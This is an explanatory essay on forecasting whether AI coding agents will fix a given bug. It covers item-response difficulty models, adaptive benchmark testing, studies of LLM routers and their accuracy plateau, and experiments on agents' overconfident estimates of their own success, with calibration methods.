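The engineer's bug scores 4 for debugging and 3 for knowledge, so D is 0.9, and an agent with an ability of 1 has a 52% chance of fixing it. If the bug scored 2 for debugging, D would be −0.1 and the agent would have a 75% chance.

To test the method, Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of the tasks at a time, estimated their difficulties from the rest, and combined the predicted difficulties with the agents' known abilities. The table gives the AUC on the hidden tasks.

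| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The oracle is a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones. Its predictions are the best possible with one ability score per agent and one difficulty score per task. Using both sources closes 54% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, 41% on SWE-Bench Pro, 35% on GSO and 30% on Terminal-Bench.

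These figures pool strong and weak agents. For an engineer who has already chosen her agent, the baseline's AUC would be 0.5, and the other figures probably overstate how well the forecasts would sort her bugs.

The results also don't show whether agents succeed on 84% of the tasks with a forecast of 84%, her threshold for the login bug. The forecasts are probably overconfident, because the formula treats each predicted difficulty as exact instead of averaging over the difficulties the task might have.

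### What the engineer has before the work starts

Nobody has a reference solution to a bug before somebody has fixed it, and the tests that will judge the fix often don't exist yet either. Ge and colleagues measured how much these contribute by withholding them from both the rating models and the regression, then adding them back one at a time. These are the AUCs for forecasts from ratings:

| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
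|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement alone | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + existing code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The second row usually describes the engineer's situation. That row has about three fifths of the full method's advantage over the baseline on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like her bug, and more than four fifths on SWE-Bench Pro. On GSO it has no advantage, scoring 0.713, slightly below the baseline's 0.718. A GSO task statement contains little more than the name of the function to speed up, and most of the useful information comes from the expert's solution.

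Embeddings of the problem statement alone do worse than ratings on three of the four benchmarks, with AUCs of 0.755 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.695 on GSO and 0.776 on Terminal-Bench. They do slightly better than ratings on SWE-Bench Pro, with an AUC of 0.726.

Forecasts for Terminal-Bench are almost as accurate when the rating model does not see the tests and solution. In the main experiment, however, the model also saw the benchmark's label of "easy", "medium" or "hard" for each task. The engineer could supply a similar label, but its usefulness would depend on her judgement.

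Ge and colleagues can't say whether tests and solutions make a task harder or only reveal difficulty already present in the statement. Strict tests could plausibly make a task harder by rejecting a fix over a detail that the statement never mentioned. Either way, an engineer who writes the tests before delegating has more information for the forecast. Adding the tests raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.797 to 0.833.

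### New agents and adaptive testing

Abilities raise a similar problem, because a newly assembled agent has no results. Ge and colleagues split the ability into a part M for the model and a part S for the scaffold:

p = σ(M + S − D)

This also lets them combine leaderboards. Few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, which links the results. In their fit, the scaffold Terminus 2 scores −0.49 and Claude Code scores −0.71, so moving a model from Claude Code to Terminus 2 adds 0.22 to its estimated ability and raises a 50% chance of success to 56%. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did perform better in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code.

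To test the split, the researchers held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. The AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that uses the share of other agents that completed each task, and 0.949 for the oracle. On Terminal-Bench, the three figures were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935. These results are close to the oracle's and show that the method can estimate the ability of a new combination of model and scaffold. But because other agents had already tried every task, they don't show how well the method would work on a new task.

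The method also can't handle a model or scaffold that is missing from the data, and its scaffold scores are often unreliable. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, which leaves little data for separating their contribution from the model's. Scaffolds that happened to run with a strong model tend to get high scores. The results also give little reason to add the model and scaffold scores rather than combine them another way. On SWE-bench Verified, taking the larger of the two scores gave an AUC of 0.937 on hidden results, against 0.939 for the sum. Ge and colleagues warn that the model's and scaffold's contributions may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

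Estimating an entirely new model's ability requires running it on some tasks, and adaptive testing keeps the number small. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly picks the most informative task for the current ability estimate, runs it and updates the estimate, stopping once the uncertainty is small enough. In the Rasch model, the information from one task is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a task with an almost certain outcome adds little to the estimate.

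The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Forty tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing provide 10 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.32. An error of that size would move a forecast from 50% to 58%. It would take 111 tasks with a 90% chance of success to reach the same precision.

Ge and colleagues tried this with 30 hidden agents on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the sum of the model and scaffold scores. Before any runs, the average error in estimated ability was 0.79, which could turn a 50% forecast into 69%. A method that started without those scores and picked tasks at random needed about 10 tasks to match that accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate. A full run of the benchmark's 500 tasks costs $350 to $500 on average, so 40 tasks would cost roughly $28 to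 $40.

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller savings. It tested nine models in two scaffolds on repairing security flaws, and reached comparable ability estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler selection methods. The best agent succeeded only 28% of the time, so many of the tasks were probably too hard to be informative. When the pool has no suitable task, *SecProbe* has a team of agents write one.

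*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose developers repeatedly test new versions on 519 questions, which takes about three hours each time. The study used 287 earlier test runs to fit the questions' difficulties and 287 later ones to check how well part of the test could predict the full score. With 100 questions, Rasch-based adaptive testing missed the full score by 2.92 percentage points on average, barely better than the 2.94 for random questions. A model with several abilities per version reduced the error to 1.97 points. With 200 questions, the error was 1.37 points for Rasch-based adaptive testing and 1.79 for random questions.

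Meta nevertheless adopted a fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because it was simpler to run. The set's error was 2.65 points with 100 questions and 1.40 with 200. A hundred questions are a fifth of this benchmark, so Meta had less room for clever selection than Ge and colleagues did.

Adaptive testing improves only the estimate of the agent's ability, A. The engineer also needs D, the difficulty of her bug, which she can't learn by running the agent on other people's tasks.

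### Forecasts for an unseen benchmark

A private project with no record of agents' attempts resembles a benchmark that nobody has run. Ge and colleagues simulated this case by fitting their method to three benchmarks and forecasting results on the fourth.

| Forecast | SWE-Bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: model's average success rate | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
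| Both | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

Ratings alone now predict better than ratings and embeddings together, so what the regression learns from embeddings seems more specific to the benchmark than what it learns from ratings. All of these forecasts are much worse than the oracle's. They also use information from the tests and reference solutions, so an engineer who has neither should probably expect worse forecasts.

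The AUC also doesn't measure whether a predictor rates a whole project as too easy or too hard. Average difficulty differed widely between benchmarks in a joint fit to all four. It was −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. If a predictor underestimates the difficulty of every bug in a new project by 2 units, the AUC for those bugs doesn't change, but the agent will fix only half of the bugs to which the predictor gives an 88% chance.

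Ge and colleagues regard forecasts for an unseen benchmark as a coarse first estimate, to refine once some results come in. The engineer could get results by running the agent on bugs her team has already fixed, after removing the fixes from the code and its history. Suppose the method gives the agent a 70% chance of fixing each of 20 old bugs, which predicts 14 successes, but the agent fixes only 8. Adding 1.25 to every difficulty lowers the prediction to 8. The same correction lowers a forecast of 88% for the new bug to 68%, which is below her threshold for the login system.

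## The view that a trained router can pick the right model

The forecasts so far have been for an agent the engineer had already chosen. If she has several agents at different prices, she also has to decide which one should fix the bug, and a router can choose for her.

The case for routing is that models fail on different tasks and differ enormously in price. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) reports results on 5,193 prompts from RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models. The best single model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 81.2% and cost $17.24. The cheapest overall, Mistral-7B, scored 57.1% and cost $0.71. An oracle that sent each prompt to the cheapest model with the best answer would have scored 94.5% and cost $1.27. *LLMRank* excludes prompts that no model solved, which makes all three scores somewhat high.

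Most research on routing concerns queries like these, which a model answers in a single response. An agent's task takes many steps, so the results apply only indirectly to the engineer's bug.

### Predictor and selector

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, divide most routers into two parts. A predictor estimates each model's chance of success, p, and a selector picks the model with the highest utility:

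U = (1 − λ)p − λc

Here c is the model's cost divided by the most expensive model's cost on the same query, and λ is the weight on cost. The selector chooses by accuracy alone when λ = 0 and by cost alone when λ = 1.

Suppose a run costs $2 with a cheap agent and $12 with a strong one, so c is 1/6 for the cheap agent and 1 for the strong one. For a routine bug, the predictor gives the cheap agent a 90% chance of success and the strong agent a 95% chance. With λ = 0.02, their utilities are 0.88 and 0.91, so the router picks the strong agent. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.79 and 0.76, so it picks the cheap one.

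The engineer can work out λ from her stakes. Her expected value from delegating is p(V + L) − L − c, with c now in dollars, so each percentage point of success probability is worth a hundredth of V + L. The utility formula ranks the agents in the same order as expected value if (1 − λ)/λ equals V + L divided by the cost of the most expensive run. V + L is $130 for the internal tool, which gives a λ of 0.085, and $500 for the login system, which gives a λ of 0.023. The table adds a harder bug and assumes that checking the work costs $18 with either agent.

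| Bug | Chance of success (cheap / strong) | Expected value, cheap agent | Expected value, strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, internal tool | 90% / 95% | $67 | $63.50 |
| Routine, login system | 90% / 95% | $30 | $45 |
| Hard, internal tool | 40% / 75% | $2 | $37.50 |
| Hard, login system | 40% / 75% | −$220 | −$55 |

For the hard bug in the login system, the router would pick the strong agent, but the engineer should give the bug to neither agent. A router only has to rank the agents correctly. If the predictor overstated both agents' chances of success by 15 points, the router would make the same choice, but delegating would look like a gain of $20 instead of a loss of $55. Good routing results therefore don't show that the forecasts are accurate enough to decide whether to delegate.

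### How routers predict success

A nearest-neighbour router converts the query to an embedding, finds the past queries with the most similar embeddings, and uses each model's success rate on those queries as its predicted chance of success on the new one. If the cheap model fixed 30 of the 50 most similar past bugs and the strong model fixed 42, the predictions are 60% and 84%. The router needs a store of past results but no training.

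A classifier is a small neural network that takes the embedding and outputs a probability of success for each model. Training on past results can teach it which features of a query matter, whereas the nearest-neighbour method relies on overall similarity.

Pairwise ranking learns from comparisons between two models' answers to the same query. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats the other equal the difference between the two models' ratings. This has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second AI model in place of the task. People can vote on which answer is better, so the method doesn't need an answer key. But the engineer can't use the ratings alone to determine whether the better agent's chance of success is above her threshold, since both agents might be almost certain to fail.

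If a router uses item response theory with one ability score per model, the strongest model has the highest predicted chance of success on every query. Such a router can save money on easy queries but can never be more accurate than the strongest model alone. A router with several ability scores per model can send different queries to different specialists.

William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of using an ensemble of models dates from around 2018. An early example for language models was FrugalGPT (2023), a cascade that starts with a small model and moves to larger ones if the answer seems unreliable. With the two agents above, a cascade on the hard bug would cost $2 plus a 60% chance of another $12, or $9.20 on average, provided someone can tell when the cheap agent has failed. RouteLLM (2024) instead trained a router on human preferences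 to choose between a weak and a strong model before either had answered. Later routers choose among more than two models.

### Twenty-one routers, one plateau

Designers of new routers usually present evidence that their router beats earlier ones, but different designers tend to use different models and data. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions, trying six embedding models. The table shows Zooter, which was the best method on average, and an example of each type of predictor, with cost ignored. Lu and colleagues built the Nine-by-30k benchmark from nine models' answers to about 31,000 queries.

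| Router | Accuracy on Nine-by-30k | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Zooter | 68.38% | 77.01% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.36% | 76.95% |
| Pairwise ranking (Elo) | 68.34% | 76.93% |
| Classifier (MLP) | 67.98% | 76.46% |
| Item response theory (MIRT) | 66.64% | 73.60% |

The top five methods on each benchmark differ by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any pair they tested. Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, comes second overall. The item response router has a low average partly because its score depends on the embedding model. On RouterBench it scored 80% with three of the models but 64% with another.

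Here the oracle picks a model that answered correctly if any did. Even the best router on each benchmark scores 10.6 to 29.4 points below it. Lu and colleagues call this the routing plateau.

The benefit of routing varied widely between benchmarks. The oracle's lead over the best single model ranged from 11.4 to 37.2 points. On the benchmark with the 11.4-point lead, no router came within 10.6 points of the oracle, so the best router gained at most 0.8 points over always using the best single model. On the benchmark with the 37.2-point lead, the best router gained at least 7.8 points.

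The plateau also appears when the results account for cost. On Nine-by-30k, the top five differ by 0.18 points of utility on average across values of λ from 0.2 to 0.9. Those values suit large volumes of cheap queries. Even λ = 0.2 implies that V + L is only $48 for the engineer, or four times the cost of the most expensive run, so the results that ignore cost are closer to her situation. However, only 16 of the 5,000 test queries in Nine-by-30k involve writing code, which is her kind of work.

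### Why the routers stop at the same place

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and little about which model will succeed on a particular query. They tested this on hard queries, meaning those that at most about 30% of the models (or at most three models, in a small pool) answered correctly. Routers chose models in nearly the same proportions on hard queries as on all queries, and strongly favoured the model with the best average. Correct answers to the hard queries were spread much more evenly across the pool.

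| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Hard queries | Share of the gap to the oracle from hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| RouterBench | 11 | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 43.2% | 80.7% |

So hard queries account for between half and four fifths of the gap, although they are a minority on every benchmark. This is discouraging for engineers, because routers choose worst on the tasks where the choice of agent matters most.

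Two of the routers may pick different models on up to 70% of queries, depending on the benchmark, yet their accuracy typically differs by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Each succeeds on some queries where the other fails, and these wins almost cancel out. We would expect this if, in most of their disagreements, the routers had little basis for choosing one model over the other.

Training adds little to a router's concordance, which is the share of cases in which it ranks a model that answered a query correctly above one that did not. Concordance resembles the AUC, except that it compares different models on one task instead of different tasks for one model. Guessing would score 0.5. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours score 0.665 and 11 other routers score between 0.637 and 0.667. No trained router beats nearest neighbours by more than 0.006 on any of the five benchmarks.

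Better training might have helped, so Lu and colleagues expanded the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, tripled the size of the embedding model, and trained it together with the router instead of leaving it fixed. They tried this on eight routers:

| Change | Gain in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger embedding model | 0.13 |
| Training the embedding model with the router | 0.42 |
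| More than ten times the data | 0.47 |
| More data and joint training | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

With all three changes, average accuracy rose from 68.14% to 69.38%, still 13.27 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.38% with the extra data and the larger embedding model but no training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the text of a query may not contain enough information, and suggest also giving routers the beginning of a model's answer.

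### How much of the gap is luck?

Part of the oracle's lead could come from lucky guesses. If each of nine models has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a query, at least one will be right 87% of the time. The oracle would then score 87%, even though no router could do better than 20%.

Lu and colleagues checked for this by collecting ten answers from each of the nine models to each of the 5,000 test queries. They counted a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's score fell only slightly, from 82.7% to 81.7%. Its lead over the best router's original score of 68.4% shrank from 14.3 points to 13.3, so about 93% of the gap remained.

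This makes it unlikely that one-off luck explains most of the gap, but the 13.3 points are not a like-for-like comparison, because Lu and colleagues did not rescore the router with the new labels, and its score might have changed too. Majority labels also hide some of the randomness in a model's answers. If the best model for a query is right 60% of the time, the label will probably count it as a certain success, although a router that knew the exact odds would still fail on 40% of attempts. If the best model is right 40% of the time, the label will probably count the query as a certain failure. The first error raises the oracle's score and the second lowers it, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

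### Against one good model

The simplest alternative to a router is to send every task to the model with the best average performance. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten routing methods with this baseline. Its data cover 33 models and 21 datasets, including SWE-bench and τ²-Bench, which tests conversational agents that use tools. This makes its data closer to agent tasks than those of Lu and colleagues.

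In the study's cost-aware comparison, routers chose among 13 leading models from 2025, of which GPT-5 was the best. The most accurate router beat GPT-5 by about 4%, and the largest cost saving at GPT-5's accuracy or better was 31.7%. Several routers never matched GPT-5. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many companies' models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. It chose from OpenRouter's own pool, which users can't change, so that result reflects the pool as well as the router.

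Avengers-Pro did best, and no other method in the comparison was both cheaper and more accurate. It groups past queries into clusters by similarity and chooses a model based on how each one did on the relevant cluster. Several of its designers also wrote *LLMRouterBench*, which is a reason to repeat the test elsewhere. On the other hand, the baseline had an advantage, because it was the single model that Li and colleagues picked as best after seeing all the scores.

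In a separate experiment with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that sends each dataset to the model with the best score on it. Their gains may therefore come from little more than distinguishing broad types of question, such as mathematics and code. That is useful for a service that receives every kind of question, but much less useful to an engineer whose tasks are all bugs in one project, because a single agent may be the best choice for nearly all of them.

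Li and colleagues give figures for two routers on the 410 queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly. The routers picked a model that answered correctly 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Picking a model at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the routers could predict success on these queries, but only weakly.

### What routing saves

The stronger argument for routers is that they save money. When Agrawal and Gupta's router gave cost a medium weight, it came within 1.8 points of GPT-4's accuracy on RouterBench for $1.41, about a twelfth of GPT-4's cost. When it ignored cost, it scored 84.3% for $5.78, beating GPT-4 at a third of the price. The models it chose from date from 2023, when GPT-4 was far more expensive than the alternatives, so Li and colleagues' 31.7% saving is probably a better guide to what a good router saves with newer models.

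The best router also depends on how much the user cares about cost relative to quality. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routers over a pool of 18 open-weight models, varying the weight given to cost. RouterDC came first on general questions when only quality counted, scoring 80.6% against 70.3% for always using the largest model. It came tenth of eleven when cost was weighted most heavily. However, the largest model is a weak baseline because it may not be the most accurate in the pool.

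Feng and colleagues also tested routing in multi-agent systems, where one agent might plan and another carry out the work. The router chose a model for each agent. Six of seven trained routers beat a system that used the largest model throughout, and the best averaged 76.5%, compared with 71.5% for that system. However, the tasks were still general questions, and the baseline was again the largest model.

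For a single delegated task, the savings can be small compared with the stakes. A 31.7% saving on the strong agent's $12 run is $3.80. In the login system, where V + L is $500, a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of success would cancel that saving. In the internal tool, the drop would have to be about 3 points. Routing makes most sense for someone who delegates many tasks on which a failure does little harm.

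### The router in ChatGPT

The largest public trial began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

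Only measured correctness is direct evidence of success, and people's preferences can favor a different model. In a trial by Feng and colleagues, 15 people on Slack compared pairs of answers. In the test sessions, always choosing the largest model matched their preferences 42% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the smallest.

GPT-5's router reportedly malfunctioned on launch day, which led some users to think that GPT-5 was worse than earlier models, according to iAfrica. Others found the routing opaque and unreliable, or suspected that OpenAI was using it to steer costly requests to cheaper models, The Decoder reported. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

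Yet the router did bring reasoning models to many people who had never selected one. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures measure how many people used reasoning models, not whether the router sent those models the right queries.

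On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note and attributes the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasises that people expect a faster answer to be a better one. Either explanation would be a reason to route fewer queries to a slow, expensive model even if the router predicted accurately. The usual utility formula omits speed, but Li and colleagues found two models with similar accuracy and cost on τ²-Bench that took 262 and 32 seconds.

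OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* still mentioned automatic routing as an option for business customers in March 2026. For free users, OpenAI later chose a single default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions, according to The Decoder, so the user again decides which questions are hard. In November 2026, OpenAI extended automatic model choice to Dots, its always-on agents. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that Dots will pick a model for each task from a line-up that includes GPT-6 Astra and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra, and can use more than one model on the same task.

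## The view that the agent can judge its own chances

Unlike ability scores and routers, asking the agent doesn't require a record of past results. The engineer can give the agent the bug report and read-only access to the code, then ask how likely it is to fix the bug. The agent can check things that a fixed set of ratings might miss, such as where else the program uses the faulty function. If it also has some usable sense of its own limits, its answer will reflect its own abilities and not just those of agents in general.

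Early work gave some reason to think that an agent can judge its own chances. According to Kaddour and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure in 2022 called P(IK), for "probability that I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But answering a factual question mostly depends on whether the model has learned the fact, while fixing a bug takes a long series of edits and commands, any of which can go wrong. Two studies presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested whether models can also predict success on such tasks.

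### Estimates before, during and after a run

Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the run, the second agent could search the files and their history but could not run or change any code, which stopped it from starting on a solution. After the run, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of the review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

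| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average after review | Average after bug hunt | AUC before | AUC after review | AUC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The study's best-known result, that an agent with a 22% success rate predicted 77%, comes from the review. Gemini's estimates before the run were even higher, averaging 99%, so they differed too little to be much use for ranking the tasks. As probabilities, all three models' advance estimates were less accurate than a constant guess equal to each model's actual success rate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34, compared with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the constant guess.

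All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the run than in the standard review, even though the review had more information. With 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the run, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it could not confirm the name of a setting the fix depended on. The reviewing agent read a tidy patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. The bug hunt should counteract this effect, and it raised the AUC for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT.

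Estimates made during the run were no more reliable. Between one quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell by about as much on runs that went on to succeed as on runs that failed, so the drop was little help in deciding which runs to stop.

Asking another model may not help either. Before the run, all three models estimated the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

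Other studies of agents found similar problems. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.57 for stated confidence on SWE-bench Verified. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three ways of eliciting confidence that it tested. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it. That could explain overconfidence during a run, but not Gemini's estimate of 99% before a run started.

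### Learning from costly failures

The other ICLR study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, but successive Claude models did seem to improve.

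Barkan and colleagues then made failure costly. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, which the model could accept or decline. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. The model could do half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They repeated this with 512 sequences of contracts.

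Only some models learned from this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. Yet Sonnet had not become better at ranking the tasks. To see how its profits could still rise, suppose a model can complete 70% of the contracts in the half it rates highest and 30% of the rest. Accepting everything earns nothing. Accepting only the top half earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents per contract offered, with the same ranking.

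All the models remained overconfident, and their average estimates stayed above 50% even after they had failed half the time. Their decisions were roughly consistent with those estimates, since each model accepted a contract when its estimate was above a fairly steady threshold, so the losses came mainly from the estimates themselves. The test was simpler than real delegation in that it used only tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, which left out most of the borderline cases.

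In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success again after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

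Claude's confidence therefore rose during the run in this study and fell in the other. The studies used different Claude models and tasks, and they also asked about confidence in different ways. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. A change in confidence partway through a run may depend as much on how the question is asked as on how the work is going.

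### Correcting overconfidence

If an agent ranks tasks well, its overconfidence is easy to correct, provided someone has kept a record of its estimates and results. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) compiled such a record in mathematics for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. Of those, 87 were clearly stated and still open. Going by its estimates, the model should have settled about 54 of these, but it settled nine. It did tend to give higher estimates to the conjectures it settled, with an AUC of 0.71.

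| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 33% |

The correction in the last column replaces each stated chance with the share of conjectures in that band that the model settled. The top band contains only one conjecture, which the model failed to settle, so it gets the same forecast as the band below. Otherwise a stated 90% would become 0%, lower than the forecast for a stated 80%.

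This lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.084. Most of the improvement comes from lowering every forecast, since stating 10.3% for every conjecture would score 0.093. Only the remaining 0.009 comes from the ranking. The scores of 0.084 and 0.093 are both slightly optimistic because they were calculated on the same conjectures used to make the correction. The ranking still matters for decisions. A mathematician who attempts only conjectures with at least a 30% chance of success would try all 87 based on the stated forecasts, but only the top nine based on the corrected ones.

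The correction requires pairs of estimates and outcomes from the same agent on similar tasks, including tasks with low estimates, and it requires more pairs than this study provides. Three successes in nine attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 65%. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 85 attempts in that band alone.

A formula with only two fitted numbers can make do with less data. Platt scaling, a standard method, turns a stated chance q into a corrected chance p by

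log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b log(q/(1 − q))

A negative value of a lowers all the forecasts, and a value of b between 0 and 1 brings them closer together. GPT-5.2-Codex's advance estimates averaged 70%, but its success rate was 35%. With b fixed at 1, setting a to −1.47 lowers 70% to 35%. It also lowers the engineer's 72% to 37%, just below her 38% threshold for the internal tool, and 92% to 73%.

But GPT's forecasts ranked the tasks poorly, so a fit to its results would probably make b much smaller than 1 and put most forecasts near 35%. Gemini's forecasts were close to 100% for nearly every task, so the correction would move them all to about 22%. The corrected forecasts would be no more useful for choosing tasks than Ann's were.

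The correction also depends on how the question is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlation between any two of these was at most 0.25. In 87% of the numerical replies, the models gave a confidence of 90% or more. They passed on 27% of those questions when a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, although answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 67%. Someone who rewords the question should therefore collect new data. New data are also needed when the overall success rate changes, because this alters the relation between stated confidence and results, as *Testing-Driven Reliability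 Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

Someone who can train the model may be able to improve the ranking as well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewards an agent at each step with one minus the Brier score for a single forecast, 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In simulated household tasks, training cut a small Qwen model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 and raised its AUC in the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

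### Predictors that read a model's activations

The percentage a model gives for its chance of success may leave out information it has already computed. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts success from these activations, usually those at the end of the prompt, before the language model starts its answer.

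Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the activations over questions that the model answered correctly, and again over questions that it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w. If h is the list for a new question and m is the midpoint between the averages, then

score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

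measures how far h lies towards the correct side. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The midpoint is (2, 1), and a new question at (2.8, 0.4) scores 0.8, which suggests success. The score only ranks questions, so turning it into a probability requires a correction such as Platt scaling.

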